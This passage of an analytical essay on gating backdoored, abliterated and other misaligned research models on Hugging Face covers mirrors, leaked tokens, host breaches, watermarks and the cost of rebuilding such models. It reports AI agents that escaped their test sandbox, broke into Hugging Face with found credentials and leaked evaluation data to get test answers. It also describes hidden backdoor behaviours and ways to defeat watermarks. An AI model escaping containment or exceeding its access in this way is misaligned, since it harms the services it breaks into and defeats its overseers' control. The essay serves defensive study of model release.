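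Small files are also easier to pass on. Presser said the cost of distributing very large models was one of his biggest obstacles, and he needed a free storage service to get around it. The insecure code model in the earlier example is about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick, and a LoRA adapter can be small enough to email.

A leak can also discourage developers from releasing later models. Biderman, who mostly worked on open models, warned that releasing things would become harder if people didn't respect good-faith attempts to share them. Meta had the money and the commercial motive to respond to its leak by making its next model more open. A research group whose backdoored model leaked onto a torrent site would have neither, and could easily decide to keep its next model private.

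## How else do gated weights get out, and what can the hub do?

The easiest way around the gate on a popular model is to download somebody else's copy. Gated weights can also get out through models built from the original, leaked or stolen access tokens, and break-ins at the companies that store the files. The model's author can do little about most of these, so protecting the weights depends largely on the hub.

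### Mirrors and derivatives

A mirror is a copy of a model that someone else has uploaded, often without the original gate. In the forum thread *Hugging Face Gated Community*, a user asked why Meta had rejected their request for Llama 3.2. The first reply, "Try unsloth's ungated models," came from someone who had used them from the start because getting permission was too much trouble. Unsloth makes fine-tuning software and uploads its own versions of many popular models. In another thread, *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a user whose requests for several Llama models had been pending for some time got the same advice and took it.

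These copies don't necessarily break any rules, since Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 allows redistribution under certain conditions. But the terms on a misaligned research model will often forbid redistribution. The author can then ask the hub to remove a mirror, but has to find it first.

It is an open question whether anyone has mirrored a gated misaligned research model, such as Russinovich's backdoored models or Young's abliterated versions of OLMo-2-32B. Searching for a model's name finds only mirrors that kept the name. An author can also compare file hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents, to identify an exact copy even if it has been renamed. But converting the weights to another format changes the hash, and people who upload models for home computers routinely do this. Young's models seem more likely to be mirrored than Russinovich's because they are in greater demand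 and have an automatic gate.

A derivative is a model made from another by fine-tuning, merging or compressing its weights. It isn't gated automatically when the original is, and it may lack the original's warning. Suppose an approved user fine-tunes the insecure code model from the earlier example to explain its code in Portuguese, then uploads the result without a gate or a warning. The trigger may still work, but somebody who finds the new model while searching for Portuguese coding assistants has no reason to suspect it's there.

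Researchers can share such work as a LoRA adapter without giving away the original model. The adapter contains only the changes that produce the Portuguese explanations, so users still have to get the backdoored model through its gate. This works only if the adapter builds on the gated model. If the misaligned behaviour is itself released as an adapter for a public base model, anyone with a copy of that small file can reproduce the behaviour.

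### Shared and stolen tokens

If a student leaves an access token on a shared laboratory server, anyone who can read the token can download any gated model the student has access to, and the model author's access report still shows one approved user.

Developers also leak tokens by accident, usually by uploading a script with a token pasted into it. In December 2023 Lasso Security found more than 1,600 exposed Hugging Face tokens on the hub and on GitHub, according to SC Media's *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on its Spaces platform*. Two years later another security company, Wiz, found that 65% of 50 leading AI companies had leaked secrets on GitHub. One company's tokens, found in a deleted copy of a code repository, gave access to about a thousand private models on Hugging Face, according to ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* (2025). Wiz tried to warn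 every affected company, but half of its warnings either never arrived or got no response.

Those thousand models were private, which is stricter than gated because outsiders can't even see a private model's page. If AI companies lose tokens like this, some university researchers surely do too.

In 2024 Hugging Face disclosed that someone might have gained access to secrets, including access tokens, stored on its own Spaces service, which hosts demonstrations of models. The company revoked those tokens and said it would phase out its older tokens in favour of fine-grained ones, whose owners can limit what they do. A token restricted to one public model can't be used to download a gated one. This works only if users choose narrow permissions, and a model's author can't see whether they have.

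A leak through a stolen token is particularly hard for an author to trace. All the records lead to the token's owner, who passed the author's checks, kept every promise on the form and may not know that anything has happened.

### Break-ins at the host

A gate controls what the hub gives to ordinary visitors, but someone who breaks into the hub's own systems may be able to bypass it. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) describes how Wiz researchers used their own accounts to reach other customers' models and data on Hugging Face and two similar services. Wiz reported the weaknesses, and all three companies fixed them.

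The most serious known intrusion at Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolated environment and searched for the answers, which they guessed Hugging Face might host. According to OpenAI's technical report, one agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset on the hub, all with permission to change files. The agents used some of these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to break into its systems.

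The two companies' accounts differ in emphasis but fit together fairly well:

| | Hugging Face's account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | Several internal clusters | Code run on 41 servers that process datasets, and full control of at least one machine |
| Credentials | Several belonging to its services | Production credentials, and credentials for the company's messaging platform |
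| Internal material | A limited set of internal datasets | Limited internal data and four private code repositories |
| Customers' material | Five datasets | Some private evaluation data, copied into a public dataset |
| Public models | No evidence of tampering | No theft or alteration mentioned |

Hugging Face published the first notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, before anyone had publicly connected the attack with OpenAI. The company reported no evidence of tampering with public models. This is only partly reassuring for someone who has uploaded a gated model, because an intruder can copy a file without changing it. The company was still working out whether the attack had affected customers' data, and it advised users to replace their access tokens.

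A later timeline from Hugging Face deals with copying more directly. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its finding that the only customer content accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the test the agents were taking. Another version of the passage, quoted on the links page skybrian, adds that the intrusion affected no other customer-facing models or datasets. So there is no sign that gated weights got out.

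This may have more to do with the agents' goal than with how well the hub protected its models. They were looking for the answers to a test and took the files that seemed to contain them. An intruder looking for a particular backdoored model might have used the same access to take it.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset on the same site. This is close to the kind of leak that people who release gated models fear. An intrusion can make restricted files public on the hub itself, without a torrent.

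### When the approved user's host gets hacked

Fireworks AI, an American company that runs and trains open models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two break-ins in the autumn of 2026. In early October it reported that somebody had used its internal credentials to get into customers' accounts. It first said it had found no evidence of access to customers' models, but later corrected this and reported that the intrusion had also affected "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts (TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* quotes both statements). The French technology site Clubic describes the models as unfinished weights.

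The second break-in began on 23 October at an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day the attackers used that access to get into Fireworks' development systems. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the attackers reached tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. The Russian business site Инк lists model weights among the compromised material, based on Fireworks' statement of 9 November.

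Fireworks believes the attackers mainly wanted to run AI models at other people's expense. Nobody has publicly identified a misaligned research model among the exposed files. But many researchers rent computers to fine-tune large models, and an approved user who does this copies the gated weights to a machine that the model's author has never assessed. In the second break-in, the weak point was one of the rental company's own suppliers. The weights could therefore be stolen even if the user kept every promise on the access form. The model's author could use the form to ask where the user plans to run the model, or require the user to delete copies from rented machines when the experiment ends.

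The corrected statement also shows why authors should treat an early breach notice as provisional. "No evidence" in the first week may only mean that the investigation hasn't got far.

### Could a gate follow the model?

Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh (2025) point out in *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* that direct copies and derivatives of a gated model don't have to keep its gate, which makes the gate easy to get around. They propose that hubs extend the gate to these models and enforce this automatically by checking how similar each upload is to existing models. Their paper is mainly about models fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's writing, for example in fraudulent emails. They call their suggestions somewhat speculative and don't test them.

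The hub can easily recognise an exact copy from its hash. To recognise a fine-tuned or converted copy, it has to compare the weights themselves. This is particularly hard with misaligned research models because most are fine-tuned from a popular public model and closely resemble thousands of harmless models with the same base.

As a simplified example, suppose the base model's weights form an arrow of length 100, and fine-tuning moves its tip by 1. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for unrelated directions. If two teams fine-tune the base for unrelated purposes, their models will have a similarity of 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999. A check that compared whole models would therefore gate nearly everything built from that base.

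The hub should therefore subtract the base model first and compare only the changes.

| Uploaded model | Similarity of its changes to those of the gated model |
|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1 |
| Copy with further training of length 1 | 0.71 |
| Copy with further training of length 5 | 0.20 |
| Unrelated model with the same base | 0 |

The numbers are based on the assumption that the further training moves the weights in an unrelated direction. A threshold of 0.5 would then catch the lightly modified copy but miss the heavily modified one, even though the planted behaviour may survive in both. Lowering the threshold catches more copies but also flags more models that aren't copies. The hub has over 2.6 million public model repositories, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% would wrongly gate more than 2,600 of them.

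Abliterated models would cause many false alarms, because two people who use the same method on the same base model may independently make nearly the same change. The hub would mistake the second model for a copy of the first. This might be acceptable if the gate is there because the behaviour is dangerous, since the second model behaves in much the same way. But the second author has good reason to object if the gate is there so the first author knows who has their file.

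If someone removes a backdoor with a method like Chen and colleagues', the repaired model may still be similar enough to the original to trigger the check, so the hub would need a way for the uploader to appeal.

Someone also has to review the access requests. If the original author reviews them, a small research group could end up deciding who may use dozens of other people's models. If the derivative's creator reviews them, the new gate is only as strict as that person wants it to be. I would let original authors choose whether their gate passes to derivatives, and I would start with exact copies and simple format conversions, where mistakes should be rare.

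An uploader can defeat the check by training the copy much further or by merging it with other models. They could also train a fresh model on the gated model's answers, which carries over some of the behaviour but none of the weights. The simplest way is to upload the copy to another site, which Hugging Face doesn't control. An inherited gate would mostly catch people who upload a derivative without thinking about the terms. For a model organism that few people want to steal, these people may well be the most common source of leaks.

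### Could a watermark identify the source?

The second proposal from Iofinova and colleagues is to change the weights slightly in every downloaded copy, so that the hub can trace an unauthorised copy to its source. Mistral's watermark on the leaked "miqu" model is a precedent. The paper doesn't specify a method, but a simple one could work like this:

1. The hub chooses a million of the model's weights and gives each user a secret random pattern of a million pluses and minuses.
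2. When the user downloads the model, the hub raises each chosen weight by a tiny amount *ε* where the pattern has a plus and lowers it by *ε* where it has a minus.
3. If a copy turns up elsewhere, the hub subtracts the original weights from it and compares the remainder with every user's pattern.

The score for user *i* is

*s*<sub>*i*</sub> = (1/*Nε*) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *m*<sub>*ij*</sub>(*v*<sub>*j*</sub> − *w*<sub>*j*</sub>)

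where *N* is the number of marked weights, *m*<sub>*ij*</sub> is +1 or −1 according to the user's pattern, *w*<sub>*j*</sub> is the original weight and *v*<sub>*j*</sub> is the weight in the leaked copy. The score is 1 for the user whose copy leaked. For everyone else it is close to 0, because an unrelated pattern disagrees with the remainder about as often as it agrees.

Further training doesn't necessarily hide the mark. If it moves each weight at random by about ten times *ε*, the movements largely cancel out over a million weights. The scores typically shift by only about 0.01, so a score of 1 would still be unmistakable.

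Several approved users could weaken the mark by combining their copies. If two users average their files, each scores about 0.5, which still identifies both. With ten users, the scores drop to 0.1, and users who carefully compare their copies could probably weaken the mark more than averaging does. Someone could also reorder the model's internal units without changing its answers, and the hub would then have to restore the original order before comparing files. A new model trained on the leaked model's answers would not carry the mark.

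A more basic limitation is that the mark identifies an account, which may not belong to the person responsible.

| How the copy got out | What an inherited gate does | What a watermark reveals |
|---|---|---|
| An approved user uploads it to the same hub | Covers the new copy if it is similar enough | The user's account |
| An approved user uploads it to another site | Nothing | The user's account |
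| Someone downloads it with a stolen token | Nothing, unless they upload it to the hub | The account of the token's owner |
| An intruder takes the original from the hub's storage | Nothing, unless they upload it to the hub | Nothing, because the original has no mark |
| An approved user passes it on privately | Nothing | Nothing, unless the author obtains the copy |

A watermark may be more useful before a leak than after one. An approved user who knows that the file is marked has a reason not to share it, so the author should mention the mark on the request form. The mark won't deter someone using a stolen token.

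It would also make the model slightly less useful as a shared test. Every user would get a different file, so two laboratories could no longer compare hashes to confirm that they had tested the same model. The marks should be too small to change most answers, but when two words are almost equally likely, a tiny change can affect which one the model produces. Before relying on such a scheme, the author would need to check that the planted behaviour is the same in several marked copies.

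### What does the hub remove?

The hub can also take a model down or limit access to it. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. The word "designed" matters because an abliterated model will help with an attack if asked, but its uploader can say that they only wanted it to stop refusing. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops the abliteration tool Heretic, says that removing the refusals turns a model into nothing more than "an answering machine".

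In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a modified version of the Chinese open model GLM-5.3 that its creator had advertised as "abliterated for offensive cyber". In November another abliterated GLM-5.3 by the same creator was still available to users who accepted its conditions. The creator claimed that this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left others up.

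Hugging Face may have acted on the first model because its name stated a forbidden purpose and the second one's didn't. If so, an uploader could comply by changing the description and leaving the weights alone. That wouldn't explain why a GLM-5.3 derivative from another uploader was still online with the description "built for offensive cybersecurity". Hugging Face may not have dealt with that model yet, or may have acted on the first one because of a complaint. The conditions on the second model may also have had nothing to do with the decision.

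The policy could also create problems for honest researchers. Read literally, a ban on models designed to generate malicious code might cover a backdoored research model like Cao and colleagues', which outputs a command that deletes the user's files. A clear research purpose and a manual gate would presumably help, but an author would be wise to ask the hub before uploading such a model.

Two older cases also involve models that their creators knew were harmful. In 2022 the researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J-6B, an open model from EleutherAI, on three and a half years of posts from one of 4chan's most toxic boards. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4Chan* reports that he deployed bots running the model on 4chan, where they wrote over 30,000 posts in 48 hours. Kilcher called this a prank. He then uploaded the model to Hugging Face for anyone to download, although he had said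 it wasn't ready to be deployed anywhere. Hugging Face later disabled access to the model, but it is unclear whether the hub tried gating it first.

In 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited the same base model to give a false answer about the first Moon landing while otherwise behaving normally. It uploaded this model, PoisonGPT, under a name that looked almost exactly like EleutherAI's, to show how easily a user could download a tampered model by mistake. Hugging Face took it down. The misleading name was probably at least as much of a problem as the false answer. A researcher who wanted to share such a model for study could have given it an honest name, a warning and a gate.

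A hub could impose a gate as a compromise between leaving a model up and removing it. An automatic gate would at least show users a warning before they download the files and stop anonymous downloads. A manual gate would achieve little if the uploader handled the requests, because someone who advertises a model for cyberattacks is unlikely to turn many people away. For a manual gate to work, the hub's staff would have to review the requests, and there might be thousands of models to cover. Removal takes much less work, which may be one reason a hub would prefer it.

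Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that this is still different from offering models without safeguards to everybody. On that view, taking a model off a hub can be worthwhile even though copies survive.

### Will the hub have to restrict access?

Irene Solaiman, whose scale of openness was described earlier, is now Hugging Face's policy director. Clubic reports that in November 2026 she said she worried that repeated attacks would force open platforms to restrict access, just as open models had gained a lot of public support. According to Wiz, at least nine AI development platforms had reported intrusions in October alone.

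Platforms could allow only verified members to publish models, or examine developers' profiles before letting them use certain functions. Both measures would hinder independent researchers and amateurs, who already struggle to get through manual gates.

A hub could also verify the identity of people who upload models. A gate checks the people who download a model, but most of the leaks a hub can see involve an upload. If uploaders had to prove their identity, an approved user might hesitate to post an open mirror, and an impostor would find it harder to pass off a backdoored model as someone else's work. But verification would also discourage people with good reasons to stay anonymous, and a verified user could still carelessly upload a derivative.

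For now, Hugging Face is trying to avoid such restrictions. It has expanded its monitoring, tightened its network controls and begun replacing its administrators' access tokens more often, so that a stolen one soon stops working. GitHub did something similar with npm, its registry of JavaScript packages, cancelling old tokens and limiting how long new ones last. Zach Steindler, a security engineer at GitHub, says that platforms can improve security without shutting contributors out. Solaiman acknowledges that not every platform can afford this kind of monitoring. An author choosing where to host a dangerous model should therefore consider how well the host protects its own systems, in addition to its gate settings.

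## Whom does a gate stop?

Downloading a gated model requires an account, a click and sometimes a wait. How much this helps depends on how badly someone wants the file and what they would do with it. The insecure code model from the earlier example, with a backdoor that a trigger phrase activates, illustrates these differences.

### A developer who loads the model by mistake

A developer who copies the repository's name from a list of coding models into a script can download ungated weights without opening the model card. A gate makes the script fail, so the developer has to open the page, which carries the warning. This works equally well with automatic and manual approval. Manual approval adds a reviewer who may notice that "customer support" is a strange use for a backdoored model, but most developers who read the warning will leave before requesting access.

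Only the person who fills out the form sees the warning. Afterwards, any script with that account's token can download the model, so a colleague who takes over the project may never see the warning. Someone who gets a converted copy through Ollama, a program that downloads and runs models on a home computer with a single command, won't see it either. The author can cover some of these cases, with or without a gate, by putting the warning in the repository's name. A name like "insecure-code-backdoor-8b" appears in every script that loads the model.

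The damage from an accident depends on how often the model misbehaves. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025) describes models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice that gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions up to 40% of the time. A developer would probably notice that in testing.

At the other extreme, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five models that misbehave only when their standing instructions say that nobody reviews the answers. Under that condition, one of them stops warning users about obvious dangers. A company could use this model for months without harm unless the model's instructions happened to say that answers go unreviewed. The worst accidents probably involve models between these extremes, which misbehave often enough to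 hurt users but too rarely for a quick test to show it.

### Scrapers and agents without an account

Both settings keep out a program that can't log in. The main harm they prevent is text from or about a misaligned model ending up in another model's training data. A program that collects text has little use for weights, so the gate matters mostly for the other files in the repository, such as training examples, sample conversations and the trigger.

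After Turner and colleagues released their models, a reader objected that their datasets of harmful advice were online as plain text. Another reader thought AI companies' scrapers probably open ordinary zip files, and suggested encrypting the data and putting the password in the README. The team zipped the files and apparently encrypted them later. Somebody then asked for the password, although it was in the README.

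A published password works like automatic approval, since anyone can get in after reading something. Unlike a hub's gate, the password stays with the file when somebody copies it to another site. But an AI agent can also read a password in a README. It may be able to open an account and fill out a form too, and automatic approval would then let it in immediately. Under manual approval, a reviewer might ask a question the agent can't answer convincingly. Neither setting stops an agent that uses its owner's token or, like the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, finds somebody else's credentials.

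### A curious hobbyist

Someone who reads about the insecure code model on a forum may want to try it for an evening. They will download it if there is no gate, and probably still will if the gate approves requests automatically. If they have to wait a few days for an answer, many will lose interest.

Nobody seems to have measured this effect. The nearest evidence comes from 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of models with their safety training removed. It found 1,643 projects on GitHub that use or recommend such models. Developers started about 30 of these projects a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The growth began in mid-2025, as Ollama's model library was maturing and before a new tool greatly increased the supply of uncensored models that November. Ollama appears in 43% of the projects' README files, compared with 14% for direct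 downloads from Hugging Face.

10a Labs concludes that developers use the models that are easy to install, and that total supply matters less. The timing shows only a correlation, and the survey didn't examine gates. But if convenience matters this much, many casual users should choose a different model rather than fill in even a short form.

The main benefit of a gate is that fewer people hold a copy, which lowers the risk of a leak. Hobbyists rarely intend harm, but they may upload a copy carelessly. The gate also excludes outsiders who sometimes do useful work. Shawn Presser, for example, never had Meta's approval, but he fixed the default settings that made LLaMA's output so poor.

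### Someone who wants to pass the model off as safe

A bad-faith requester needs only one copy of the model. Automatic approval barely slows them down, since they can open a throwaway account and invent an affiliation. Manual approval stops some of these requesters. The reviewer in the earlier screening example refused half of them, though fewer if they tried again from a new account.

The eventual victims never see the gate or its warning, so they have to find the problem themselves. According to AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, people typically trust a model after running it on a sample and checking that the output looks right. More thorough testing can also fail. Kane and colleagues tested their five models and five clean versions with ten known methods of drawing out hidden behaviour, collecting 100 answers per method from each model. The two groups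 misbehaved at indistinguishable rates.

They then briefly fine-tuned a small part of each model, usually between 3% and 25% of the trainable weights, on examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already had the hidden behaviour picked it up faster than a clean one. The method also distinguished seven *AuditBench* models from the ordinary model they came from. However, the tester has to guess the behaviour first, and nobody knows yet how often the method gives a wrong answer.

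Microsoft has built a scanner that doesn't need such a guess. Its researchers found that a backdoored model, when prompted in a particular way, tends to repeat pieces of the data used to plant the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner collects these pieces and ranks the likely triggers. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and the researchers had more difficulty when the output was open-ended insecure code. The model in our example would therefore be one of the harder cases.

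Because detection is this uncertain, it is worth keeping the file from some of the people who would disguise it. The scanner also makes keeping the trigger secret less useful, because someone with a leaked copy of the model may be able to use the scanner to recover the trigger from the weights.

A careful deceiver has good reason to avoid a research model, because its author and every approved user may know the trigger, and any of them could expose the backdoor. Training a new model with a private trigger would be safer. Manual approval therefore probably works best against people who want to deceive somebody but can't or won't train a model themselves.

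### A skilled attacker

Either kind of gate does very little to stop an attacker who can train models and only adds to their work. They can apply under a false name, steal a token or build their own version, and building one leaves no record with the model's author.

Yu and colleagues trained their attacker against a defender that kept improving, which presumably makes it much harder to reproduce than a model made with one round of fine-tuning. If they had gated the attacker with manual approval, even a skilled person might have found it easier to forge an application than to rebuild the model.

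| Who | Main harm | No gate | Automatic approval | Manual approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer who makes a mistake | Accidental deployment | May never see a warning | Large reduction: the script fails and the page shows a warning | Slightly larger: a reviewer may question the planned use |
| Scraper or agent without an account | Files enter training data | Can take everything | The login keeps it out | The same, and a reviewer may catch an agent that opens an account |
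| Curious hobbyist | More copies and careless uploads | Downloads the model | Small reduction: some won't fill out the form | Larger: many give up or choose another model |
| Someone passing the model off as safe | Victims run a backdoored model | Downloads the model | Almost none: false details are enough | Some: the reviewer refuses part of them |
| Skilled attacker | A planned attack | Saves some work | None | Very little, unless the model is hard to rebuild |

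### What does it cost to build another one?

A gate can't delay anyone for longer than their quickest way past it takes. If a convincing false application takes a day and rebuilding the model takes an afternoon, the gate delays a skilled attacker by one afternoon.

Kane and colleagues give unusually complete figures for training their models. Each model has eight billion parameters and was trained on about 7,200 examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model, wrote the examples from a description of the behaviour and three handwritten samples. Training took about two hours on one H100, a graphics processor for data centres. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, each run costs roughly $6. Their five models and five clean versions used 33.4 hours of processor time, but ten runs of that length would need only 21, so they may have repeated some.

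The behaviours in *AuditBench* need a similar amount of data. The versions trained on conversations used 6,000 transcripts per behaviour, half showing the behaviour and half ordinary chats. One training pass over them produced a LoRA adapter.

Two figures from other work allow a rough estimate of the training time. In a worked example from *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), 100 training runs take 80 hours on an A100, an older processor, or about 48 minutes each. Each run trains a seven-billion-parameter model on 6,000 examples. At Kane and colleagues' pace, training an eight-billion-parameter model on the same number of examples would take about 21 minutes on an H100. The estimates for *AuditBench* in the table assume that training time grows in proportion to model size.

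Some behaviours take far less data to train. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes models that learned from about 1,000 examples to exploit flaws in how their work is scored, and others that learned from about 20 examples to flatter users.

| Model | Parameters | Training data | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kane and colleagues' hidden behaviours | 8 billion | About 7,200 examples, five passes | About 2 hours |
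| *AuditBench*, smaller version | 14 billion | 6,000 transcripts, one pass | 0.6 to 1.6 hours (estimate) |
| *AuditBench*, larger version | 70 billion | 6,000 transcripts, one pass | 3 to 8 hours (estimate) |
| Exploiting the scoring | 7 to 20 billion | About 1,000 examples, five passes | 17 minutes at 8 billion parameters (estimate) |
| Flattering users | 7 to 20 billion | About 20 examples, ten passes | Under a minute at 8 billion parameters (estimate) |

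The *AuditBench* estimates could be several times too low, because its transcripts are conversations with several turns and may be longer than the examples in the other two papers. The larger model also needs more than one processor at a time. Even at four times the highest estimate, the rent would stay below $100. The figures leave out the second stage of training, which taught the models not to admit to their behaviour. Somebody who only wanted the behaviour could skip that stage.

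The team generated the transcripts with a version of Claude trained only to be helpful, which outsiders probably can't use. But it published the transcripts along with the models. If it had gated the weights and left the data open, a skilled person could still have trained a similar model on the data for the price of a meal. An author who gates a model because it is dangerous should therefore consider gating its training data too.

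Emergent misalignment can appear in even smaller models. Turner and colleagues saw it in a model with half a billion parameters, which a good home computer could probably train. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the smallest possible kind of LoRA adapter, attached to a single layer, made between 9.5% and 21.5% of answers misaligned, depending on the training data. The team generated its new sports and finance data with GPT-4o, a commercial model.

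Besides paying for processor time, a beginner has to learn how to train a model and how to check that it still works. Even researchers can damage a model's general abilities while planting a behaviour, as happened with the Pando models. Anyone who wants to pass a model off as normal needs to avoid that damage. A gate on a well-made organism therefore withholds somewhat more than a few hours of processor time, though mainly from people without much experience.

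### What can people download instead?

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or "heretic", after the abliteration tool of that name, according to Stokel-Walker. He doesn't give a source for the figure, but two larger surveys support its general size:

- 10a Labs found 3,471 original uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. GPT-5 sorted the repositories, and no human checked a sample.
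- Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, counted 11,598. Their definition is broader and includes models that had no safety training to remove, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, which people had downloaded over 19 million times.

The supply of uncensored models has grown quickly. Heretic, a tool that reduced uncensoring a model to a single command, came out in November 2025. Producers released about 89 original uncensored models per month before then and about 338 per month in the four and a half months afterwards. Other accounts compress many of these models so that they run on ordinary computers. The most prolific one, which made 36% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found, takes public requests.

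A person who wants a chatbot that doesn't refuse can usually use any abliterated model that is capable enough and does answer. If they can't get access to Young's gated OLMo-2 models, they will choose another from the search results, which may well be newer and more capable. The gate on an abliterated model therefore prevents little harm, unless the model is clearly better than the alternatives or is the first abliterated version of a powerful base model.

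A model with a rare hidden behaviour is harder to replace than one with a common behaviour. Someone who wants a chat model that writes insecure code after a particular phrase won't find thousands of them on the hub. They have to get past the gate or train their own, and a beginner may fail at both. The gate therefore does more here to stop the few people who want such a model for a bad purpose.

The availability of substitutes also matters for honest users. A researcher who can't get a particular abliterated model can often run the experiment on another one, but comparing a detector with published results on the insecure code model requires that exact file, not a rebuilt version. So a gate on a rare model organism prevents more misuse per person refused, but each mistaken refusal also does more damage to research. Few misusers are likely to want such a model, so quick and fairly generous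 manual approval is reasonable.

### Is an unreliable barrier still useful?

Solaiman calls gating a downloadable model "unreliable as a technical mechanism", because researchers share within their own circles. The model's author can't tell whether an approved user has lent someone a password, shown the model on a shared screen or sent the weights. She adds that this doesn't make gating ineffective, since it still puts obstacles in the way of sharing.

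Sceptics of gating can build a strong case on Solaiman's first point. The people with the worst intentions have the most reason to make the effort to get round a gate, while honest users lose time and are sometimes refused. She adds that whoever runs the gate makes decisions that help to concentrate power. This matters less for a research group with one backdoored model than for a large company, but it still matters if the group can turn away its critics.

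Supporters can answer that most people aren't determined attackers, and that even a gate that attackers can bypass stops crawlers and developers who would download the model by mistake. This argument is convincing, but it supports automatic approval just as well as manual approval. To justify the extra work and delay of manual approval, an author has to expect that some people want to misuse the model but would give up, fail the review, or be unable to rebuild it. Such people surely exist, but nobody knows how many.

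### Has anybody misused a research model?

Criminals do use uncensored models. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications built on them and found 32 listings about such models on three underground forums, mostly for sexual role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced users there taught beginners to build cheap alternatives to commercial crime chatbots. 10a Labs classified 411 of its 1,643 GitHub projects as explicitly malicious, again without human checks. The people in these surveys wanted models that obey them, so a model organism that flatters users or skips half of a task would be no use to them.

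There seems to be no public record of anyone misusing a research model organism, whether gated or open. AISLE writes that tampering with models "has already happened in the wild", but its example is PoisonGPT, which a security company uploaded as a demonstration. GPT-4chan did reach unsuspecting people, but its own creator deployed it. A download gate would have stopped neither, because those responsible already had the weights.

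The absence of known cases is weak evidence that these models are safe to publish. A backdoor is designed to go unnoticed, and a company that discovers one may prefer not to announce it. Somebody who passes off a research model as an ordinary one will change its name, so a victim who finds the backdoor may not know where the model came from.

A lack of reported misuse is less reassuring when fewer cases become public, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each of the 56 models in *AuditBench* independently had a 5% chance of having been misused, which would mean about three cases on average. If every case became public, the chance of hearing about none would be 0.95<sup>56</sup>, or about 6%. If only one case in ten became public, the chance would be 0.995<sup>56</sup>, or about 76%, and we could conclude very little from hearing about none.

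The absence of known victims is even weaker evidence about gates. Researchers have published many more model organisms openly than behind a gate, and the open ones have no known victims either. If gates were preventing a lot of misuse, similar misuse should have shown up among the open models, at least where the harm is easy to see. The record is equally consistent with effective gates, a lack of interest in these models, and misuse that nobody has traced.
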